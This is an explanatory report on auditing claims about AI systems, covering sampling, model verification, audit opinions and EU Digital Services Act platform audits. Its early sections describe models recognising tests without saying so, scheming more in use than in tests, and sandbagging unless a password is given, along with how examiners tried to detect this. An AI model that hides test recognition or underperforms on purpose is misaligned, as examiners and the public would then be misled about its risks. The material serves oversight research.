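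Examiners cannot rely on a model's written output to reveal whether it has recognized a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In a separate evaluation, a model mentioned being tested in only about 9% of transcripts. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how often models recognize a test without mentioning it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

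Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside examiners can conclude. Apollo Research found no severe misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on the same model, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

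### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose the assistant complies with 3% of harmful requests in ordinary use, three times the limit in the refusal claim. In testing, it recognises 80% of the requests as tests and refuses all of those, so its failure rate falls to 0.6% (20% × 3%). It then has about a 17% chance of getting through 299 requests without a failure, compared with about 0.01% if it could not recognise tests.

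A larger sample makes the problem worse. In 10,000 requests, the examiner would find about 60 failures, far fewer than the 100 expected from an assistant at the 1% limit. The examiner would be almost certain that the claim was true, even though the real failure rate was three times the limit. Sampling more requests reduces random error, but not the error caused by a difference between the tests and real use.

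If the examiner knew that the assistant recognised 80% of the requests as tests, they could count only the other 20% and ask for about 1,500 clean results instead of 299. At 99% recognition they would need about 30,000, and at 100% no number would be enough. In practice, examiners don't know the percentage, and they can't get it from *EvalDetectBench*, which measures how well models rank transcripts when asked. The requests that a model fails to recognise may also differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

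Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap the *evaluation differential*:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use

In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, even though the rate in tests was only half the claimed maximum.

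They also prove that an average score cannot reveal a difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. If half of the observations come from tests and half from use, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. Most safety tests are even more limited, because they include no observations of real use.

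A harmful answer in a test still shows that the assistant is able to give one. Test results are weaker evidence of how often it does so in use. If the model suppresses the behaviour during tests, the measured rate can be below a limit that the actual rate exceeds. The refusal claim is that the rate is below such a limit, so its test results need support from other evidence.

### Whether examiners can detect sandbagging

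Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, mainly threatens claims that a model lacks an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners could detect it. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team produced five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Entering the password proved that the hidden ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the examiners. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

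In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and study the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly accused all three honest ones, so it classified one of the five correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. An examiner who accused every model would have done equally well. In an easier practice game, the team also missed one of two sandbagging models.

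As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, one blue team and ten models across both games are too few to give a general detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the examiner and be harder to catch.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. When the researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, all recovered full performance. Some honest models also improved, so improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters when checking a claim that a model lacks an ability, because the examiner needs to know what the model can do, not why it did badly before.

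The examiner needs permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on, and for a dangerous task that answer may be difficult or unsafe to produce. Training on different tasks did not work. The passwords may also have made the underperformance easier to remove than it would be in a model that developed it another way.

Simpler methods are less promising. Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable even when the model does not sandbag. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging, and a smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to 6. Three other ordinary models made no such mistakes.

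Psychologists have a method for detecting people who fake memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and has well under a 0.1% chance of getting 10 or fewer. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform and did not find the expected pattern. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. An examiner therefore cannot treat a score near chance as evidence that a model is trying its best.

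### Partial remedies

Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-4 to rule out material deception by a developer, and that level is not yet feasible. In the meantime, examiners can combine several partial remedies. Some work better against a dishonest developer than against a model that recognises tests.

| Remedy | Against a dishonest developer | Against a model that recognises tests | What it assumes |
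| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model's internals | May reveal abilities that the developer trained the model to hide | May reveal recognition that the model does not mention | The examiner can interpret the signals and has the right model |
| Records of real use | May reveal failures missing from the developer's tests | Allow a direct comparison between tests and use | The records are complete and genuine, and the behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
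| Surprise inspection | Gives staff little time to prepare | Little help, since a request may still look like a test | Nobody warns the staff |
| Protected whistleblowers | May reveal what documents leave out | Help only if an employee has noticed the problem | Someone knows and feels safe enough to speak |

Access to a model's internals is the most direct way to study whether it recognises that it is being tested. An examiner can suppress the internal signs of recognition, repeat the tests and see whether the failure rate rises. A rise from 0.6% to 3% would mean the original result was misleading, unless the intervention caused the rise by damaging other parts of the model's behaviour. An unchanged rate is reassuring, but the examiner may have suppressed only some of the signs. In the sandbagging game, measurements of internal activity correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but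 also wrongly flagged honest ones.

Checking records of real use is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on the road. An examiner could compare 3,000 harmful requests from the tests with 3,000 similar ones from users. If the assistant complied with 18 of the test requests and 90 of the real ones, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The examiner would have to score both sets by the same rules, ideally with graders who did not know which set an answer came from. This works for common kinds of harmful request, but there may be hardly any real requests for help with a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no real use to compare.

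Models could find it harder to recognise tests built from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation and replacing the assistant's last reply with a new one from the tested model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model from the original conversation remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Such conversations are therefore not perfect copies of real use, though the finding does not show that models would recognise them as tests.

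Surprise inspections are more useful against deception by the developer than by the model. If an examiner opens ordinary customer accounts without telling anyone, the developer cannot easily prepare a special version for them. But a long series of carefully worded requests for dangerous information may still look like a test to the model, whoever sends it. The examiner would also have to disguise the requests, for example by mixing them with ordinary questions over several weeks.

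Whistleblowers can explain what records omit, but a safe way to speak to the examiner helps only if some employee knows about the problem. Payment Expert reports that most employees at Nate were allegedly unaware of the truth about the app's automation. If a model learned by accident to behave differently in tests, the company may have no employee who could tell the examiner.

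## Confirming that the tested system is the one in use

Suppose an examiner has tested the assistant with 531 well-chosen requests, and the graders have scored the answers correctly and found only two harmful. Customers may still have been using a different system from the one tested, and the developer may change the system afterwards.

Customers sometimes get a different model from the one they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints (addresses through which programs reach a model) at three unofficial resellers. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Because these resellers are unofficial, the results provide little evidence about the developers themselves.

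But developers can also fail to notice changes in their own systems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

Several technical checks can help close the gaps:

| Method | What it can show | What it assumes | Maturity in late 2026 |
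| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical comparison | Whether two endpoints answer detectably differently | A trustworthy reference; the developer cannot recognise the examiner's requests | Usable now |
| Replay with a shared seed | Whether an answer fits the stated model and settings | A reference copy of the model and the random seed | Usable now for models with public weights |
| Commitment to weights | Whether a file is the one the developer registered | Sound cryptography | Mature |
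| Zero-knowledge proof | That the registered model produced an output | Sound cryptography; the proof covers every relevant part of the system | Research systems |
| Trusted execution environment | That a chip ran the stated software and model | A trustworthy chip maker and no unknown hardware flaw | Hardware on sale; audits are prototypes |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody altered an entry later | An outsider holds a recent fingerprint of the log | Mature components |
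| Compute accounting | That declared work explains nearly all computing capacity | A known number of chips and accurate records of each job | Mostly proposals |

### Comparing answers

An examiner can't rely on two endpoints giving matching answers to the same request, because even a single model's answers can vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, always choosing its most likely next word, gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware were enough to change the text.

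In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead collected several answers to each request from both sources and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. With about 10 answers per request, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

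A difference does not prove that anyone swapped the model, because honest providers also choose their own settings and add their own instructions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes. They run a trusted copy of the claimed model and measure how unlikely each of the endpoint's answers is under that copy. They adjust for any shift that affects all the answers, as a change of settings would. They then count the answers that are still very unlikely and compare that count with what honest configurations produce.

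They tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, serving models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They then replaced 10% of the answers with answers from other models. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. An audit cost under $0.16 in usage fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor (GPU).

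However, the method nearly always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers. The detection rate in that case never exceeded 7%. This failure is important because an old release is what a developer might most easily leave running by mistake.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, an examiner who runs 13 independent weekly tests has a 49% chance of wrongly flagging an honest developer at least once.

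For the refusal claim, the examiner could compare the endpoint used in testing with ordinary customer accounts opened without telling the developer. The comparison would have to include harmful requests, because weaker filters may not change answers about recipes or tax. It could still fail if the developer recognised the requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could send familiar test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It also reports that software trained to tell models apart by their writing did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model.

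A shared random seed makes the comparison much stricter. Models normally pick each word partly at random, but the seed fixes the random numbers. The examiner feeds the developer's answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the same seed leads to the same words. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) matched when the provider was honest. 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. The method requires nothing extra from the developer, but the examiner needs the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the examiner would probably have to run the check on the developer's premises.

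### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a large file. If the developer registers a fingerprint of the model's weights before testing, the examiner can later recompute it, and even a small change to the weights will produce a different fingerprint. This check takes little computation, but it shows only that two files are the same, so the developer could still register one model and run another.

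A zero-knowledge proof can show that the registered model produced a given answer. The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves, without revealing the numbers, that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone with the fingerprint of the weights can check the proof. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated benchmark score.

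Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but making one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that its method takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it uses a faster GPU, but it does not yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve, which does keep them secret, takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses.

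At that rate, proving a 1,000-token exchange with a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token would take about 11 seconds. Proving the examiner's 531 test requests would take under two hours, but proving a million customer requests would take about 130 days on the same hardware. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded that the technique still needed research and development and that its cost was far from commercially viable for frontier models. None of the four vendors it examined offered the technique. Its conclusion still seems right for proving every answer a popular assistant gives, but too pessimistic for proving a few hundred test answers.

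Checking only part of the calculation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in a sample of a model's layers and reports a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model. An examiner who checks eight of 80 layers at random has a 90% chance of missing a change to one layer, but any of the eight should reveal the change if the developer replaced the whole model.

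Existing proofs also cover only the language model's calculation, not its tools or the rest of the system (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). A proof for the refusal claim could therefore be valid even if the developer had switched off a separate filter. The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to simpler arithmetic, so the examiner needs to know whether customers get the converted version or the original.

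### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains fingerprints of the software it loaded. An examiner can use the attestation to confirm what software is running without trusting the company that runs it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which neither side has to show its secrets to the other:

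1. The developer sends an encrypted model into the protected area, and the examiner sends in an encrypted test.
2. The computer runs the test and publishes the result with fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test questions.
3. When a customer later uses the model in another protected area, each answer comes with evidence that the same model produced it.

The last step addresses the first gap, but only for customers who check the evidence. A developer could still send everyone else to an ordinary server.

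The researchers tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 requests from each of three benchmarks. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed model 58.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the compression and a shorter limit on text length. The developer can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but with a gap this large, the audit of the compressed model is weak evidence about whether the original meets a strict limit.

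Newer GPUs have built-in protection that slows them much less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, including one running a 229-billion-parameter model. Some standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. On the older H100 chip, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that without protection a 7-billion-parameter model produced 17.7% more text per second and a 30-billion-parameter model produced 21.1% more.

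Neither study tested whether the protection can withstand an attack. Researchers have broken such environments before, and a flaw in the chip could let a developer forge the evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors, so that readers can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the model or the test questions.

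### Logs and computing power

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters an entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. An outsider has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the developer could rebuild the whole log without being detected. The fingerprints take very little time to compute. In an experiment in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the internal values from one run of a model took 5.8 milliseconds.

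Such a log is good evidence that nobody rewrote the history of filter changes after the examiner asked for it. It does not show that the entries were true or that staff recorded every change.

Compute accounting is a way to detect activity missing from the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could produce a receipt for each job and show that the receipts add up to the total capacity of its data centres. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If receipts account for 6.9 million, only 300,000 are left, too few for a secret training run that needs a million.

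The argument fails if the receipts overstate the work. In this example, padding them by 15% would hide about another million chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and that someone might exploit the difference between the work done and the work required. Limiting the connections between groups of chips avoids this problem, because chips that cannot exchange data quickly cannot share a large training run.

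Compute accounting is mainly useful for checking claims about a whole company, such as a claim that it has no undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues consider the method technically difficult and expect examiners at the lower AALs to take most claims about computing use on trust. The cost of compute accounting in a working data centre is still unknown.

### Proving the wrong thing

All these methods provide evidence about which computation ran, but they cannot show that the test measured the right thing or that the requests were representative. If the examiner's attacks are too weak, 299 refusals are uninformative even when a zero-knowledge proof confirms them. A model that recognises tests can also behave differently in use while its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, stay the same.

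A proof also does not show how many other tests the developer ran. If the assistant were exactly at the 1% limit, a developer that tried 20 separate sets of 299 requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could publish a valid proof of only that result. The examiner can prevent this by choosing the requests and registering a fingerprint of them before the test starts.

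### A date or a period

Accountants have long dealt with systems that change after an examination. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months, and describes the tests and their results.

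A Type 1 approach to the refusal claim might establish that on July 1 the developer had a system for retesting the assistant after every filter change. This is useful when a control is too new to have a history, but the developer could stop using the system on July 2. A Type 2 approach would check whether staff used it all summer.

Even a Type 2 report relies on samples. Suppose the developer weakened the filters for two days in August. An examiner who tested on one random day each week would have more than a 70% chance of missing both days.

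A Type 2 report also goes out of date. If a customer reads the summer's report in December, it doesn't cover October or November. Companies often address such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed. The accountant gives no assurance on this letter.

### What happens after the examination

ISAE 3000 requires the examiner to consider relevant events up to the date of the report, including those after the period the claim covers. Suppose the claim covers the summer and the refusal report is due on October 20. If the developer finds on October 10 that one server ran without filters in August, the examiner has to investigate whether the claim is still true. If the developer releases a new model on October 12, the claim is unaffected, though readers would probably want to know about the release.

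After signing, the examiner does not have to keep looking for problems, but must respond on learning of a fact that might have changed the report had it been known then. The examiner would have to respond to evidence in November that someone had falsified the August log, but usually not to a new kind of attack invented in November, because the claim covers only the defined set of requests.

These rules suit a claim about the past, but most customers read the report to decide whether to use the assistant now. They can use automatic monitoring to learn when the system has changed. Chauvin and colleagues look for requests where two words are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. At the setting with the least randomness, the answers start sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one of the words appears.

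Researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public records confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The researchers found suitable requests for 78% of a larger set of 131 endpoints, so the method does not work everywhere. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a related method can detect even a single step of further training if the endpoint reveals how likely the model considered each word.

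These monitors can detect a change but not whether it matters. A harmless software update might set one off, while a weakened filter might go undetected because the monitoring requests are innocuous and would pass the filter either way.

### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and means of access. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would automatically be flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. They also propose reassessing slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously.

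The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material, and there is no consensus on this. If every edit invalidates the report, a developer that changes its assistant weekly will never have a valid one, but if the developer decides which edits matter, it may call all of them minor. It therefore seems best to agree before the examination on which changes will invalidate the report, and to use a log or an outside monitor to report changes.

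Suppose the October report contains the findings below, and the developer then gives the assistant new standing instructions (a system prompt), adds web search, and finally replaces the model.

| Finding | New system prompt | New tool | New model version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant complied with under 1% of the defined requests from July to September | Still true | Still true | Still true |
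| The same rate applies today | Lapses until retested | Lapses until retested with the tool | Lapses |
| Five specialists could not get weapons help from the model in four weeks with its filters off | Mostly survives | Survives for the model alone, not for the model with web search | Lapses |
| Staff retested the assistant after each filter change in the summer | Still true | Still true | Still true |

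The new system prompt does not change the model's weights, so the specialists' work on the model is still relevant, especially if they tried many instructions of their own. But a sentence telling the assistant to be as helpful as possible might make it refuse less often. The examiner could check for a large deterioration with 59 new requests, but would need 299 clean results to conclude again, at 5% risk, that the failure rate is below 1%.

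Adding web search is a bigger change. The assistant may now find information that the model never learned, and a web page may contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to misbehave. If the defined set has no attacks of this kind, the parties would have to revise the criteria as well as repeat the test.

When the developer replaces the model, the examiner can reuse the requests and scoring rules but not the results. The finding about staff is still some evidence of how carefully the developer works, though the examiner would need to confirm that staff followed the same procedure for the new release.

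Retesting the refusal rate after each change would be easy, but repeating four weeks of work by five specialists would be much harder. If the developer replaces its model every two months, a finding about the model's abilities that takes four weeks to produce will be out of date about half the time, unless the specialists can start before the release.

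## Writing and reading the conclusion

An examiner has to reduce months of evidence to a paragraph or two, and many readers will look at nothing else. Under accounting standards, including ISAE 3000, the examiner can give one of four conclusions. In an *unmodified* conclusion, the examiner endorses the claim. The examiner gives one of the other three if the claim is materially wrong or if there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The choice among those three depends on which problem the examiner found and how much of the claim it affects.

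| | The problem affects part of the claim | The problem affects the claim as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The claim is materially wrong | *Qualified*: fairly stated "except for" the part that is wrong | *Adverse*: not fairly stated |
| The examiner lacks evidence | *Qualified*: fairly stated "except for" whatever the missing evidence might have shown | *Disclaimer*: no conclusion |

For the refusal claim, an examiner might qualify the conclusion if the developer had lost the filter log for one week in August. If the assistant complied with 3% of the requests all summer, the examiner should give an adverse conclusion. If the developer withheld all evidence of which configuration customers were using, the examiner should disclaim a conclusion. A reader should treat a claim with a disclaimer as unexamined, and ask why the evidence was missing.

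Sampling can leave an examiner unable to reach either an endorsement or an adverse conclusion. In the plan for the refusal claim, the examiner sends 531 requests and can endorse the claim at 10% risk if no more than two answers are harmful. Three harmful answers would be a rate of about 0.6%, which is too high to support the claim but gives no reason to call it false. By the same standard of evidence, the examiner would need at least nine harmful answers to show that the true rate was above 1%. With three to eight, the test supports neither conclusion, and an examiner without time for a larger test should disclaim.

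### Three conclusions on the refusal claim

Suppose the examiner found two harmful answers, confirmed that customers had the tested configuration, and checked the log of filter changes. At reasonable assurance, the conclusion could be:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that from July 1 to September 30 the deployed configuration complied with under 1% of requests drawn from the defined set is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the criteria in Appendix A.

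A reader may infer that the examiner looked for ways the statement could be false and considers it unlikely that the rate reached 1%. The examiner endorsed only that limit, so a reader would be wrong to infer that the rate was 0.4%, even though two failures in 531 requests is about 0.4%.

At limited assurance, after much less work, the examiner could write:

> We interviewed four employees, compared the result with those of the two previous quarters and read 60 randomly chosen answers from the developer's tests. This is substantially less work than reasonable assurance requires. Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is materially misstated.

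A reader may infer that there was no obvious problem in the places the examiner looked. If 3% of all answers had been harmful, a random sample of 60 would still have had a 16% chance of containing none. The answers also came from the developer's tests, so they are weak evidence about what customers received.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the examiner reports a result and stops there:

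> As agreed with the developer and its insurer, we sent the 500 requests in Appendix B to the public app on September 14 and scored the answers under the rules in Appendix C. The assistant complied with six. We give no opinion or conclusion on the developer's statement.

Six out of 500 is 1.2%, but this doesn't show that the claim is false. The reader knows only how the assistant answered those 500 requests on that day. The parties chose the requests, perhaps because they were difficult. Even if the requests had been a random sample, an assistant with a true rate of 0.9% would comply with six or more about 30% of the time.

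### The expectation gap

The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what readers think an audit promises and what it actually does. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

Some readers expect more assurance than any examiner could provide. A parent who hears that an assistant "passed an audit" may believe it will never give a child a harmful answer. Clearer reports can help prevent such misunderstandings.

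Other readers reasonably expect something that the standards do not require. For example, many people probably assume that auditors authenticate documents. If enough readers need that, the standards should be changed to require it.

Sometimes readers understand the standards correctly and the examiner has not followed them. When inspectors later find that an audit rested on too little evidence, better explanations would not have helped the people who relied on it. Examiners have an interest in blaming the whole gap on readers' unrealistic expectations, so it's worth asking which cause applies in each case.

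An audit report can limit who may rely on its conclusion, even when the report is public. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, an audit of the social network X covering August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, states that it is intended only for X, the European Commission and the national regulator. BDO accepts no responsibility for it to anyone except X. Yet the law requires X to publish the report, and researchers, journalists and users read it as a public judgment on the platform.

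### The audits under the Digital Services Act

BDO's report is part of the fullest public record of reasonable assurance on algorithmic systems. Under Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with dozens of obligations. Some are as simple as publishing a contact point for authorities, while others require the platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

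The European Commission requires reasonable assurance on every obligation, and auditors must justify the size of any sample they use. For each obligation they choose one of three conclusions:

- *Positive*: the platform complied.
- *Positive with comments*: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform used.
- *Negative*: the platform did not comply.

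An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance gives no conclusion, which amounts to a disclaimer. The rules do not allow a qualified conclusion, though auditors must record any limited period in which the platform broke an obligation.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has an independent 97% chance of passing each of 80 obligations, it has only a 9% chance of avoiding a negative opinion. A platform that missed one deadline gets the same overall opinion as one that ignored half its obligations, so readers should go straight to the conclusions on individual obligations.

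### The first round

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 84% of overall opinions were negative. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, 72% were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) gives quite different figures for the same reports. Of roughly 1,300 conclusions, about 81% are compliant, 7% partly compliant and 3% non-compliant, and auditors reached no verdict on the other 8%. Only eight services have any non-compliant result, whereas KPMG's 84% implies 16 negative overall opinions.

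The "partly compliant" category, which is not in the Commission's rules, probably includes conclusions that KPMG counted as negative. Two careful readings of the same reports differ by a factor of more than three on how often auditors found a breach.

The results also varied widely between services. Zornetta's table shows Wikipedia complying with all 77 obligations that applied to it. Booking.com complied with 33 of 80 and failed 17, and its auditor, Deloitte, could not reach a conclusion on the other 30.

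X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reported nine breaches. Albert found that it was the only auditor in the round to give a negative conclusion on the management of systemic risks. FTI said X had not fully assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. FTI objected that X treated this policy only as a safeguard and had not examined the risks it might create.

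### Disclaimers during investigations

The Commission was already investigating X's risk management when FTI reached these conclusions. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok were in the same situation and gave no conclusion on risk management. EY left out 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook alone, reasoning that the Commission's investigations might produce significant evidence against the platform that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition of large audit firms, recommends that auditors give no conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

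Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the DSA contains no exception for obligations under investigation. EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work.

Holznagel's objection is convincing. In any audit, someone else may hold contrary evidence, and auditors do not normally refuse to give a conclusion for that reason. EY could have reported what it found and warned readers about the investigation. Instead, it gave readers no independent view of the obligations the regulator was most worried about.

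FTI's audit does show why the firms are nervous. FTI concluded that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it did not. But even a conclusion that turns out to be wrong gives the regulator a claim to test and shows readers how reliable the auditor is.

### How auditors tested recommender systems

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products to show each user. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and make any options for changing them easy to reach. Very large platforms must also offer a version that doesn't use profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) and *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how auditors in the first round checked compliance with these duties.

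| Service | Auditor | What the auditor reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Facebook, Instagram | EY | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach |
| Pinterest | EY | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main factors |
| Snapchat | EY | Checked whether staff had tested and approved a sample of systems under the company's own procedures |
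| TikTok | KPMG | Could not establish that the options changed recommendations appropriately throughout the period |
| X | FTI | Lacked the resources for the tests it had planned |

EY's work on YouTube comes closest to testing what users experience, and Chapman recommends it to other auditors. But EY did not report how much the recommendations changed, so an option that replaced one video in a hundred might have passed.

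A more serious problem is that EY, in the limitations section of its report on YouTube, declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. It is hard to see how an auditor can be highly confident that a platform has dealt with the risks of its recommendations while giving no assurance on the system that makes them. Anyone who read only the table of conclusions would not know about this exclusion.

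Solarova and colleagues also noticed that platforms seemed to get worse results when their auditors were candid about limits. KPMG admitted that it could not confirm the effect of TikTok's options throughout the period, and gave TikTok a worse conclusion. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's ability to tell minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", gave no accuracy figure, and reached a positive conclusion. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. But a reader who trusts a clean report more than one that admits its limits may be favouring the auditor who explained less.

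### Later rounds

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions, one positive opinion for Stripchat, and one positive opinion with comments for Snapchat. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. Negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%.

KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has some interest in presenting the audits as a success. The fall could reflect easier benchmarks as well as better compliance. But auditors did not become more lenient on everything. Negative conclusions on whether platforms promptly told people what they had decided about reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. Negative conclusions on recommender systems disappeared, after reaching 13% to 25% on the various provisions in the first round. Even so, auditors found no platform whose controls over recommendations were good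 enough to rely on without direct testing.

Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. This may reflect the counting method as much as Wikipedia's compliance. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every obligation in the article, so a single finding could count several times.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Albert argues that X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion on the disputed obligations, which BDO did. X's motive is unproven, but someone who reads only BDO's report will not learn that FTI found breaches.

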